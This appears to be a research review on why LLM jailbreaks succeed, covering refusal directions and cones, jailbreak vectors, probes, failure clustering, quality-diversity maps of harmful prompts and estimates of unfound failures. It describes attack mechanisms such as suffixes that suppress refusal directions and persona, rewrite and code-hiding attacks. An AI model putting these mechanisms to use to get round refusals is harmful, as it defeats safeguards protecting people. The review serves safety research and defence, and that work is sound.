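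Researchers usually find such a direction by taking a *difference of means*. Let $H$ be a set of harmful prompts, $B$ a set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ the activations for prompt $x$ at a chosen layer and token. The difference of means is

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x),$$

which researchers then scale to length 1. The prompts within each set differ in topic, length and style, and averaging largely cancels these differences. If the two sets are otherwise alike, what remains is mainly the effect of harmfulness.

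Researchers test whether a direction affects refusal by changing the activations while the model runs. The direction is sufficient for refusal if adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and necessary if removing it stops the model from refusing harmful ones.

### The case for one cause

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found one direction that passed both tests. According to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), they also showed that adversarial suffixes (strings an attacker adds to the end of a request) suppress this direction.

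*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) extended this to four attacks on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacks were suffixes, rewrites by another language model, prompts generated by a genetic algorithm, and human-written templates. For each attack, the researchers averaged the shift in activations that successful prompts caused. All four attacks shifted the activations away from the refusal direction (the paper's "refusal feature") far more consistently than chance would explain.

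Yu and colleagues then reran the successful attacks while holding the activations along the refusal direction at their average value for the original requests. Most of the attacks no longer worked, so they concluded that jailbreaks share a universal mechanism.

Their fix, *refusal-feature adversarial training*, builds on this conclusion. During training, they removed the refusal direction from the model's activations on harmful requests and trained the model to refuse anyway, so it had to learn to recognise harm from other signs. Ordinary refusal training used the same data but did not change the activations. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four attacks.

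| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Refusal-feature adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16.6% | 16.5% | 7.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.9% | 41.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 34.8% | 26.5% | 9.2% |

The models' scores on general tests barely changed. The training also made the models more resistant to an internal attack, in which the researchers suppressed the refusal direction inside the model instead of attacking through the prompt. This attack's success rate fell from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma.

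These numbers are stronger evidence that the repair works than that jailbreaks share a single cause. Two other kinds of adversarial training, which search for damaging changes in any direction, reduced Llama's average to 9.2% and 9.0%. A developer can therefore get most of the protection without knowing about the refusal direction, although Yu and colleagues' method needs only about a tenth of the computation.

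The training also depended on the activations containing information about harm outside the refusal direction, because otherwise the model would have had nothing to learn from. Some suffixes still worked after training, often by getting the model to switch to another language or to slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the refusal direction from more varied prompts.

### The case for several causes

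Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In every model they tested, they found *refusal cones* with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \quad\text{with all } \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

apart from zero, where the $b_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. They optimised the cone so that every direction in it would control refusal, though more of the directions they sampled worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

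Five perpendicular directions could all reflect one mechanism, just as 25 perpendicular steps can all cross one flat boundary. Adding any of the five might push a model towards refusal simply because each overlaps equally with a single underlying direction. In the simplest linear case, though, removing one of the five would then remove only a fifth of the refusal signal. The removal tests are therefore better evidence for several mechanisms than the tests that add a direction.

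Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that perpendicular directions can affect each other, because later layers mix them. They therefore used a stricter criterion based on *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions are *representationally independent* if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

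They found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this criterion. Each new one tended to have less control over refusal than the one before, but all had much more than a random direction. In one small model, removing several together had more effect than removing one, which suggests that they affect refusal in different ways. Prompts can also act on these directions, since suffixes optimised to suppress one of them jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks work by suppressing the direction, because the researchers designed these suffixes to do so.

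Later studies disagree about how many directions control refusal in a model. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) compared Qwen 3 models of different sizes. With one direction removed, the 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 73% of harmful requests, the 4-billion model answered 52%, and the 8-billion model answered only 20%. With five removed, the 8-billion model answered 73%, but the 14-billion model still answered only 19%.

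The extra directions matter less than the first, however. Removing them while keeping the first had much less effect, and adding the third or fourth made no clear difference to the model's behaviour. Winninger leaves open whether this is due to the model or to a mistake in the implementation.

By contrast, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one direction was enough to control safety refusals in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Size alone therefore doesn't explain Winninger's result. In a smaller Qwen model, several distinct directions controlled safety refusals about equally well. When the models were instructed to refuse everything, even five directions did not fully control their refusals.

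### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as missing information or a request for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6.

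If each of the 11 directions is the sum of a part they all share and a unique part perpendicular to all the other parts, the cosine similarity between two directions equals the fraction of their squared length that comes from the shared part. By this measure, the shared part makes up roughly half of each direction.

Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. Half the test prompts were harmful and half were harmless, and the unaltered models refused half of each group. With any of the directions added, Gemma 2 9B refused at least 92% of each group. The style of the refusals varied with the direction. For example, the direction computed from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human.

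However, when Joad and colleagues removed each of the 11 directions separately in three models, removal reversed fewer than a quarter of the refusals in 27 of the 33 cases. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed between 70% and 87%. This fits a shared core, since averaging over many kinds keeps what they have in common and cancels much of the rest.

They also used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A small set of features recurred across the 11 kinds of refusal, and many others appeared in only one or a few.

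The number of refusal directions may depend on how a developer trains the model. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a 1-billion-parameter model and traced its concentrated refusal signal to training examples whose refusals began with the same few phrases. Varying these openings could spread the signal over more dimensions, which made the refusals harder to remove.

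### Two tests across attack types

Jailbreaks do not necessarily act on the same directions that researchers use to control refusal. Two studies directly compared types of jailbreak and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) applied 26 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they computed a *jailbreak vector*, the average difference between the model's activations on a request with and without the jailbreak. In four older models that are easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different types had an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66. A vector for translation into Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak, was much less similar to the others.

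They then took prompts that had jailbroken a model and subtracted the vector for one jailbreak type from the activations as the model ran. They repeated this with a random vector, and with the jailbreak vector minus its component along the harmfulness direction, which is a difference of means like $r$. The table shows how many of the jailbreaks still worked, averaged over the types.

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
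|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

A vector from one type of jailbreak stopped nearly all the others, including types worded very differently. In three of the four models, much of this effect depended on the harmfulness direction. Ball and colleagues conclude that most jailbreaks work partly, but not only, by making a request seem less harmful to the model. The size of the drop in perceived harm did not predict how often a jailbreak succeeded.

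Part of this result might arise because subtracting a jailbreak vector simply makes the model refuse, however the jailbreak works. Joad and colleagues found that many different directions make a model refuse almost everything. In Qwen, the intervention did affect more than jailbreaks. It stopped almost all of them but also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points. Counting how often the model refuses harmless requests under the same intervention would help to test this explanation.

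In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods. They trained *probes*, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict from the last token of a prompt whether the attempt would succeed. When the training data included every method, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five models and over 80% on three, compared with 50% for guessing.

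Kirch and colleagues then left one of the ten most successful methods out of the training data and tested the probe on it. Average accuracy on the omitted methods ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the kind of probe. If all jailbreaks succeeded by moving the activations along one direction, a probe trained on the other methods should have learned that direction and predicted success on the omitted one. They conclude that different methods exploit distinct features of the prompt.

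However, a probe can fail this test even if the jailbreaks do share a cause. Some methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe can do well in training partly by recognising the method, which doesn't help with an unfamiliar one. A probe may also rank the new prompts correctly but put the cutoff between success and failure in the wrong place. A misplaced cutoff could explain an average accuracy of 41%, which is worse than guessing. A measure of ranking would be a fairer test than accuracy.

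Kirch and colleagues also argue that the features are partly nonlinear, meaning that no single direction captures them. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, were no better than linear probes at recognising new jailbreak methods, with both averaging just under 60% across the five models. But when the researchers used the probes to guide changes to the activations, the nonlinear probes changed the models' compliance rates more than the linear ones did. The researchers allow that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

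Probes transfer better when they only have to detect an attack. *BASIS* (2026) trained probes to detect one type of prompt injection and tested them on five others. They typically gave the right answer a probability of roughly 76% to 86%, compared with about 96% for a probe trained on all six types. Different attacks may therefore share features that a probe can detect, even if they succeed for different reasons. But these six types were fixed and fairly simple, so they may have had more in common than Kirch and colleagues' attack methods.

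### Several routes to the same decision

Part of the disagreement may arise because researchers use one name for two signals. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a difference of means taken at the last token of the user's request mostly tracks whether the model represents the request as harmful. When it is taken a few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn, it tracks whether the model is about to refuse.

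Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the refusal and harmfulness signals in Llama 3.1 8B under three attacks, and the successful prompts fell into three separate regions. Asking the model to play a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal active. Rewriting the request did the reverse, and hiding it in computer code suppressed both.

Yu and colleagues had reported that the same rewriting method suppresses the refusal direction. They measured it at the end of the user's turn, so it may have been partly a harmfulness direction. If so, the two results agree. Chua and colleagues tested only one attack of each kind, so other attacks might fall into the same three regions or add new ones.

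Jailbreaks with different causes can lead to the same final decision. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that the activations of Llama 3 8B occupy one region when it refuses and another when it complies. The model's later layers tend to pull nearby activations further into each region. Pushing the activations at the first token of a harmless answer into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse. This could explain why so many directions have the same effect, since any push across the border leads to the same region.

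The evidence therefore points to something between a single shared cause and a separate cause for each prompt. The number of possible prompts is astronomical, but researchers can control most safety refusals in small models with between one and five directions, so jailbreaks are much more concentrated in a model's activations than in its input text. But the small number of directions at the final decision doesn't limit how many ways a prompt can influence that decision. A developer who strengthens only the refusal signal may still fail to stop a request that the model doesn't represent as harmful.

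Most of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and many of the models were several years old. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) studied newer models by comparing the likely openings of a model's answer before and after an attack. In Gemma 4, 76% of the dangerous openings were not among the 100 most likely before the attack. In Qwen 3.8, 57% of the dangerous openings were already among the 100 most likely, but became dangerous only in the context of the attack. The paper presents these as patterns in the output, not causes, but they suggest that jailbreaks succeed in different ways in different models.

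## Grouping and mapping failures: what the clusters show

Looking for a shared cause inside a model requires access to its activations. Most testers have only the inputs on which the model failed, and they want to know whether those inputs fall into a few groups. Researchers have automated this grouping, and many report that failures are strongly clustered. But grouping programs will find groups in almost any data, so the reliability of such a report depends on how well the researchers checked that the groups are real.

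### From failed inputs to a description

Most of the methods use some version of these steps:

1. Embed each input, so that similar inputs get similar vectors.
2. Cluster the failures whose vectors lie close together.
3. Describe what the members of each cluster have in common.
4. Check the description on new inputs that fit it.

Researchers who work on image classifiers call the search for groups of failures *slice discovery*. A slice is a set of inputs that share an attribute. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays rely on the presence of a chest drain, a device doctors use to treat the condition. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, and the X-rays of those patients form a slice.

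*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automated the first three steps. The method embeds images with a model such as CLIP, which also embeds text, so it can match a cluster of images with a written description. It was tested on 1,235 problems, each with a known slice where the model did badly. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. Because these methods often miss real, coherent groups of failures, finding no clusters is weak evidence that the failures are scattered.

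Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested for the opposite mistake, in which a cluster suggests a weakness the model doesn't have. They showed 15 people groups of images on which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random failures. The participants described where they thought the model did badly, and the researchers collected new images that fit each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that kind of object.

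The descriptions were correct 73% of the time for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random failures, where there was no cluster to describe. Only Domino's lead over the random failures was statistically significant.

How well a description fit its group made almost no difference to whether it was correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a method designed to find failures may pick an unrepresentative sample. For example, it might select the snowy photographs that the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right, leading a person who sees only the failures to blame the snow. The three people who looked at each group all gave the same description for only 25% of groups.

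Some researchers avoid this problem by starting with the description. The method in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) tries to collect every example that fits a given description, including those the model gets right. *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) searches combinations of named concepts, such as a nearby pedestrian in bad weather, for those on which a vision-language model consistently fails. People can understand the resulting failure modes, but the search can't find a failure that the chosen concepts don't describe.

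### Contrasting failures with nearby successes

*ProbeLLM* keeps the usual order but uses successes as well as failures. For each cluster, it selects a few failures from the centre and a few from the edge, and pairs each edge failure with the most similar question the model answered correctly. A language model then describes what the failures have in common and where they stop. Human reviewers rated these descriptions highly, but Johnson and colleagues' results show that a description can fit the known failures well and still be wrong about new inputs.

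Many failures don't belong to any cluster. *ProbeLLM* uses HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and labels everything else as noise. For the five models with published figures, it labeled between 32% and 51% of the failures as noise. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found 11 clusters averaging about 14 failures each, and roughly as many failures fell outside the clusters as inside.

The search also helps to create the clusters it finds. It uses part of its budget on new topics and the rest on small variations of earlier questions, such as swapping one name for another, and it favours questions that have led to failures. These variations are close to the original by design, so when the model fails on them too, the failures form a dense group. This helps a tester confirm that a failure wasn't a fluke, but the density of a cluster partly reflects where the search sampled.

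Newer models had fewer clusters, with 16 for GPT-3.5 and 5 for GPT-5.2, but this may only be because there were fewer failures to group. GPT-5.2 failed much less often than GPT-3.5, and the two models had similar numbers of failures per cluster (about 23 and 19). The paper instead presents the decline as a sign that newer models are eliminating whole categories of failure.

*TRUE* (2026) checks a description more directly than clustering can, by testing the proposed cause of failure. It adds the suspected cause to problems the model solved and removes it from problems the model got wrong. If the description is right, adding the cause should produce failures and removing it should prevent them.

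### Why clusters need a null test

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) builds its list of error types by instructing a language model to sort errors into meaningful categories. A model that follows this instruction will return categories whether or not the errors have much in common, just as clustering software will return clusters.

Suppose we measure the heights of 100 people, and the heights form a single bell curve. A clustering program set to find two groups will split the people near the middle into a taller half and a shorter half. The average heights of the two halves will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, and an ordinary significance test will give a p-value close to zero. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, explain that such tests give false positives because they use the same data twice, once to form the groups and again to compare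 them. The clustering program HDBSCAN can leave points out of its clusters, but even random points have denser patches, which it may label as clusters.

A *null test* measures how clustered the data would look if there were no real clusters. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) describes the standard procedure. The researcher generates many artificial datasets without clusters, runs the same clustering program on each one, and scores the results. The clusters found in the actual data count as significant only if they score higher than nearly all of those found in the artificial datasets. The same work notes that researchers usually don't run such tests.

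The result depends on what "no clusters" means. *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (2022) draws its artificial data from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and spread as the real data. In a dispute over subtypes of psychiatric disorders, *Response to* (2022) argued that such a choice is an untested assumption, because there is no universal definition of a cluster. This is a fair objection to treating any one null test as final. The test is still useful, because clusters that don't stand out against even a simple alternative are not worth much.

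### FailureScope's shuffle test

In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) ran a null test on clusters of benchmark tasks. The data cover 18 models and 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models failed. The method describes each task mainly by which models passed and failed it, and gives little weight to its wording. Two tasks are therefore close together if the same models fail them, even if one is about anatomy and the other about programming.

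The method sorted the tasks into 25 clusters. To measure how distinct they were, Saban used the *silhouette*. If $a$ is a task's average distance to the other tasks in its cluster, and $b$ is its average distance to the tasks in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

This measure is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The average was only 0.12, so Saban tested whether it could have arisen by chance.

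Saban randomly shuffled each model's results across the tasks 1,000 times. This preserved each model's pass rate but removed any tendency for several models to fail the same task. The shuffled data had an average silhouette score of −0.085. No shuffle reached 0.140, the real data's score when Saban reran the clustering for this test.

However, Saban kept the cluster labels from the real data instead of clustering the shuffled data again. The program had chosen those labels to fit the real data, so they were bound to fit the shuffled data worse. In the height example, if we shuffle the heights among the 100 people but keep the labels "taller" and "shorter", the difference between the groups falls from 1.6 standard deviations to about zero, and the original split looks highly unusual. If we cluster the shuffled heights again, we get the same two groups of heights and a difference of 1.6 every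 time, which correctly shows that the original split was not unusual.

*FailureScope* reports only the weaker test. Saban writes that reclustering 1,000 times would have used most of the experimental budget without changing the conclusion. But 99 reclustered shuffles could have shown significance at the 1% level.

Missing data also affect the test. Twelve of the models had no results for three of the benchmarks, and Saban filled each gap with that model's average. All tasks from those benchmarks therefore share the same 12 filled-in values, so the tasks look alike for reasons unrelated to failure. Shuffling breaks up this pattern too, so the filled-in values may account for part of the difference between the real and shuffled scores. Other ways of handling the gaps gave 10 to 14 clusters instead of 25, with silhouettes from 0.56 to 0.78.

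Some clusters may consist of scoring errors. By the paper's counts, all four leading models failed 453 of 500 tasks from a benchmark of basic Python problems, but only 4 of 164 tasks from another programming benchmark. In a cluster about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the tasks, while Llama 3 70B, a much older model, failed only 7%. Saban tested GPT-5.4 directly but took Llama's results from a public leaderboard, so the gap seems more likely to come from differences in scoring than in knowledge. Tasks with faulty scoring could form a tight cluster that passes any null test.

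The best evidence for the clusters is that they help predict the weaknesses of a new model. Saban left out one model at a time, built clusters from the other 17, and tried to rank the clusters by how badly the omitted model did on them. With 50 tasks spread across the clusters, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, compared with 0.34 for 50 random tasks and 0.64 for 50 tasks spread across the benchmarks. With 100 tasks, spreading them across the benchmarks worked just as well. These results suggest that different models have similar weaknesses, although scoring errors repeated across models could also produce this pattern.

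Saban also applied the method to 363 conversations with five models and got a silhouette of 0.92. This is less impressive than it sounds, because five pass-or-fail results can form only 32 patterns, so many conversations must have identical patterns and lie at distance zero from one another. One of the six clusters contained 21 conversations in which nearly all the failures were GPT-5.4's, and Saban suspects a fault in the test setup.

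### Clearer tests of clustering

*CLASHarness* (2026) tests AI agents that operate computers, scoring each task with several checks. It compares the number of checks they fail with the number expected if each check failed independently. For all 15 models, results with either no failed checks or at least four were more common than independence predicts, and results with one to three were less common. For leading models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, this pattern remained on easy and intermediate tasks after the researchers controlled for differences in difficulty, which could also produce it. However, the finding only covers checks within a single task, where one early mistake can cause several later ones, and doesn't show whether the tasks that agents fail resemble one another.

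In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026) turned each cluster into a rule that a computer can apply. They had five models with up to 14 billion parameters write programs, molecular formulas and summaries, and collected the invalid outputs. A stronger model then wrote short filters to recognise each kind of error. Researchers can test such a rule by checking whether it catches an error, without judging whether the cluster looks coherent.

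A few filters often caught a large share of the errors. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote programs in MLIR, a specialised language, one filter that banned three nonexistent operations caught 35% of its errors. The three most active filters caught 52%, and all 20 caught 74%.

These errors cluster in what the models write, but the inputs that lead to them may have little in common, since a model can use the same nonexistent operation in response to many different requests. The patterns also varied between models. In MLIR, filters made for one model caught 69% of its errors but only 24% of other models' errors. Blocking one kind of error sometimes led to more of another. Filters for a small model writing TypeScript cut one kind of error from 260 to 7 in 500 programs, while a different kind rose from 23 to 51.

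### A map of harmful answers

Munshi and colleagues took a different approach and tried to map where a model fails instead of sorting failures they already had. They divided their grid of indirectness and claimed authority into 25 × 25 cells, or 625 in total, and filled the cells by *quality-diversity search*. This kind of search looks for the best example of every type instead of the best example overall. It works as follows:

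1. Start with 100 prompts that cover many kinds of harm, and have a language model place each one on the grid.
2. Pick a prompt from a filled cell and have a language model alter it.
3. Send the altered prompt to the target model, and have two other models score how harmful the response is, from 0 to 1.
4. Keep the altered prompt if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the prompt already there.
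5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has made 15,000 attempts.

A cell counts as failing if the prompt in it scores above 0.5.

| Model | Filled cells | Failing cells | Average score of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 (94%) | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64%) | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 |

Munshi and colleagues conclude that failures form extended regions, which they call "behavioral attraction basins", rather than isolated points. They describe Llama's map as one almost continuous region and GPT-OSS's as a set of fragments.

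### What a failing cell means

A failing cell shows only that at least one prompt in it made the model fail. The search made 15,000 attempts on Llama and filled 394 cells, about 38 attempts per cell, and kept only the highest-scoring prompt in each. If every prompt had the same 7% chance of succeeding and the attempts were spread evenly, the chance of at least one success in a cell would be $1-0.93^{38}$, or about 94%, which matches the share of failing cells in the real map. The map therefore can't distinguish a model that fails on nearly everything from one with failures scattered thinly across the whole grid. Testing a few dozen new prompts in each cell and reporting the share that succeed would distinguish them.

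When 94% of filled cells fail, the failures will form large connected areas however they are arranged. GPT-OSS's map would be a better test of clustering, because a third of its filled cells are safe. Munshi and colleagues describe groups of failing cells on this map, but they don't compare it with a version in which the scores are shuffled among the filled cells. Even that comparison would need care, because the search creates many prompts by moving an existing one slightly along an axis, so neighbouring cells may contain variations of the same prompt.

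The map depends heavily on the search as well as the model. With the same number of attempts on GPT-OSS, another search method filled 395 cells and found only 73 failing ones, and a third filled 217 and found none. Repeating a search can also give a different map. In three shorter runs on Mistral Large 3, the number of failing cells averaged 146 with a standard deviation of 77.

Munshi and colleagues also chose the two axes in advance, and prompts in the same cell may have little else in common. A continuous region on the map may therefore contain many unrelated failures that need separate repairs, and failures with a single cause may be spread across the grid.

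The paper reports narrow strips of lower scores on Llama's map at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, and suggests that models react to distinct thresholds of authority. Rounding might explain the strips instead. If the model that places prompts on the grid usually gives scores in steps of 0.05, few prompts will land in the rows for 0.36–0.40, 0.56–0.60 or 0.76–0.80, and rows with fewer attempts tend to have lower best scores. Rounding would also produce a strip between 0.16 and 0.20, which the paper doesn't mention.

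GPT-5-Mini's result is the most informative of the three, because keeping the best prompt would have exposed even rare failures. The paper describes the model's scores as having a "hard ceiling" at 0.50, but the ceiling probably comes from the scoring method. Half of each score depends on the judges' "safe" or "unsafe" votes and half on a confidence value, so the score can't exceed 0.50 if both judges vote "safe". The average of 0.47 may therefore reflect confident judgements that the answers were safe, rather than moderately harmful answers.

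### The claim that defences cannot remove a region

Munshi and colleagues also argue that no defence that rewrites prompts smoothly can eliminate these regions. Suppose that moving a prompt by a distance $r$ changes its harm score by at most $Lr$. Suppose also that the defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes the distance between any two prompts at most $K$ times as large. Consider a failing prompt $x$ at distance $r$ from the nearest safe prompts, which score about 0.5. The defence can move $x$ to a point at most $Kr$ away from them, so the new score $f(D(x))$ satisfies

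$$f(D(x)) \ge 0.5 - LKr.$$

The paper estimates $L = 6.75$, and $K = 13.14$ for a defence called a constitutional rewriter. Their product is about 88.7, so the right-hand side falls to zero when $r$ is about 0.006. Harm scores can't be negative, so the formula guarantees nothing beyond that distance. One grid cell is 0.04 wide, about seven times that distance. The two other defences have larger values of $K$, so their guarantees are even weaker. The paper reports no violations of the bound, but none are possible where the bound is below zero.

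Even very close to the safe prompts, the bound is below the failure threshold of 0.5, so it doesn't show that a prompt keeps failing. To show that, the paper adds the condition $G > \ell(K+1)$, where $G$ is how far the lowest score in the region exceeds the threshold and $\ell$ limits how fast the score changes as the defence moves a prompt. With the reported $G = 0.375$, $\ell$ would have to be below 0.027, about 250 times smaller than $L$, but the paper doesn't give a value for $\ell$. The argument also assumes that the defence leaves safe prompts unchanged, which is unlikely if it paraphrases every prompt.

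Munshi and colleagues tested three defences on Llama. With a defence in place, between 89% and 94% of the cells filled by the search still failed, compared with 94% before. But the search filled fewer cells, and with the constitutional rewriter it filled only 117 instead of 394. Of the cells that originally failed, 27.3% still failed under the constitutional rewriter, compared with 70.0% under paraphrasing and 76.5% under a filter for unusual text.

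The search didn't refill most of the cells outside the 27.3%, so the figure doesn't show that the rewriter made them safe. About 107 of the 117 filled cells failed, so at most ten of the original failing cells can have become safe. The search may have been unable to find prompts for the unfilled cells, or may have needed more attempts.

### Cells that fail in every model

The paper also maps five further models with 3,000 attempts each, and reports that 28 cells failed in all five. The models had an average of 146, 128, 95, 85 and 71 failing cells. If each model's failing cells were spread independently over the grid, the expected number of cells shared by all five would be

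$$625 \times \frac{146}{625} \times \frac{128}{625} \times \frac{95}{625} \times \frac{85}{625} \times \frac{71}{625} \approx 0.07.$$

The observed overlap is about 400 times the 0.07 cells expected by chance. That would be strong evidence that the models share weaknesses, as the models in studies of correlated errors do, if the search could reach every cell equally easily. But the search left most of the grid empty for each model, and only 193 of the 625 cells failed in any model. Replacing 625 with 193 in the calculation raises the expected overlap to about 8 cells, and the observed overlap is less than four times that. This correction probably goes too far, since the search must also have reached some cells where every model was safe, so the right baseline lies between 0.07 and 8 cells.

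The models may also share failing cells because the experiments were set up alike. The searches used the same kind of starting prompts, the same model to alter them and the same judges. GPT-5-Mini placed every prompt on the grid, and it may be biased towards certain values. The 12 shared cells that the paper lists fall in only five columns and five rows. If the search tries some cells far more often than others, it is more likely to find failures there in every model, even if the models have unrelated weaknesses.

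The published counts contain errors too. According to the paper, 193 cells failed in at least one model and 296 failed in none, which adds up to 489 cells instead of 625. Another table lists 173 failing cells for one search method on Llama's map, although the method filled only 45. It's unclear how much of the overlap comes from the models themselves until someone repeats the comparison with separate starting prompts, judges and models that alter the prompts for each target.

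## How much of the failure set remains unfound

Clusters and maps describe only the failures that testers have already found. To judge how far to rely on them, a developer needs to estimate *coverage*, the share of the failure set that testing has found. Nobody can measure coverage directly, because that would require a complete list of failures, but the pattern of found failures gives some information about the ones testers have missed.

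Ecologists face the same difficulty in estimating how many species they have not yet found. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned to England after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R.A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a second trip. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes this question from two others: how many species exist in total, and how likely the next butterfly is to belong to a new species. The number of unfound kinds of failure in a model doesn't determine how often users meet them. Thousands of unfound kinds might together affect one user in a million, while a single unfound kind might affect one in a hundred.

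### The Good–Turing estimate

The probability that the next test shows a new kind of failure is the easiest of the three to estimate. If $n$ random tests include $s$ kinds of failure that appeared exactly once, the *Good–Turing estimate* of this probability is

$$\frac{s}{n}.$$

For example, if 60 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 10,000 tests, the next test has about a 0.6% chance of showing a new kind. Kinds seen twice or more don't enter the formula, and tests the model passed count only towards $n$, the total number of tests.

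This works because any of the 10,000 tests was equally likely to come last. The last test would have shown something new if no other test showed the same kind of failure, which is true of 60 of the 10,000. The next test comes from the same source, so it has about the same chance of showing something new. Its true chance is slightly lower on average, because it follows 10,000 tests instead of 9,999.

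*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a guarantee for this estimate that holds whatever the kinds of failure and however common each one is. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

For 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, this comes to 5.1 percentage points, so the true probability is only guaranteed to be below 5.7%. The actual error is usually much smaller. If the rare kinds turn up independently, a count of 60 typically varies by about 8, which changes the estimate by less than 0.1 points. But guaranteeing that precision with this formula would take about 26 million tests.

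### A bound on undiscovered defects

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the same formula to the decision to release software. They treat each report from a trial version as a random draw from the user population and propose $s/n$ as an upper bound on the chance that a user meets a defect nobody has reported.

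The derivation assigns every defect reported once to a "reservoir" of countless defects, each so rare that it never appears twice. Some of these defects are more common and just happened to appear once, so the formula tends to overstate the risk.

However, the estimate is at least as high as the true value only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of runs. With 100 reports, that share rose to 89%. A developer who treats a single estimate as an upper limit could therefore be wrong almost half the time. An upper limit needs a margin for sampling error, such as the 5.1 points above, and with that margin 10,000 reports aren't enough to show that a risk is anywhere near as low as one in a million.

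The bound also depends on how people report defects. A public bug tracker usually has one entry per defect, no matter how many users encountered it, which makes nearly every defect look rare. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore recommend using automatically collected crash data. For a chatbot, even automatic records may not be enough, because a harmful answer doesn't cause a crash and a user who wanted it has no reason to report it.

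The estimate also depends on the denominator. Suppose 10,000 people try a product, 500 of them each report one defect, and 60 of the defects are reported only once. Dividing 60 by the number of reports gives 12%, the estimated chance that the next report describes a new defect. Dividing it by the number of people gives 0.6%, the estimated chance that the next person to try the product reports a new defect, which is closer to what the developer wants to know.

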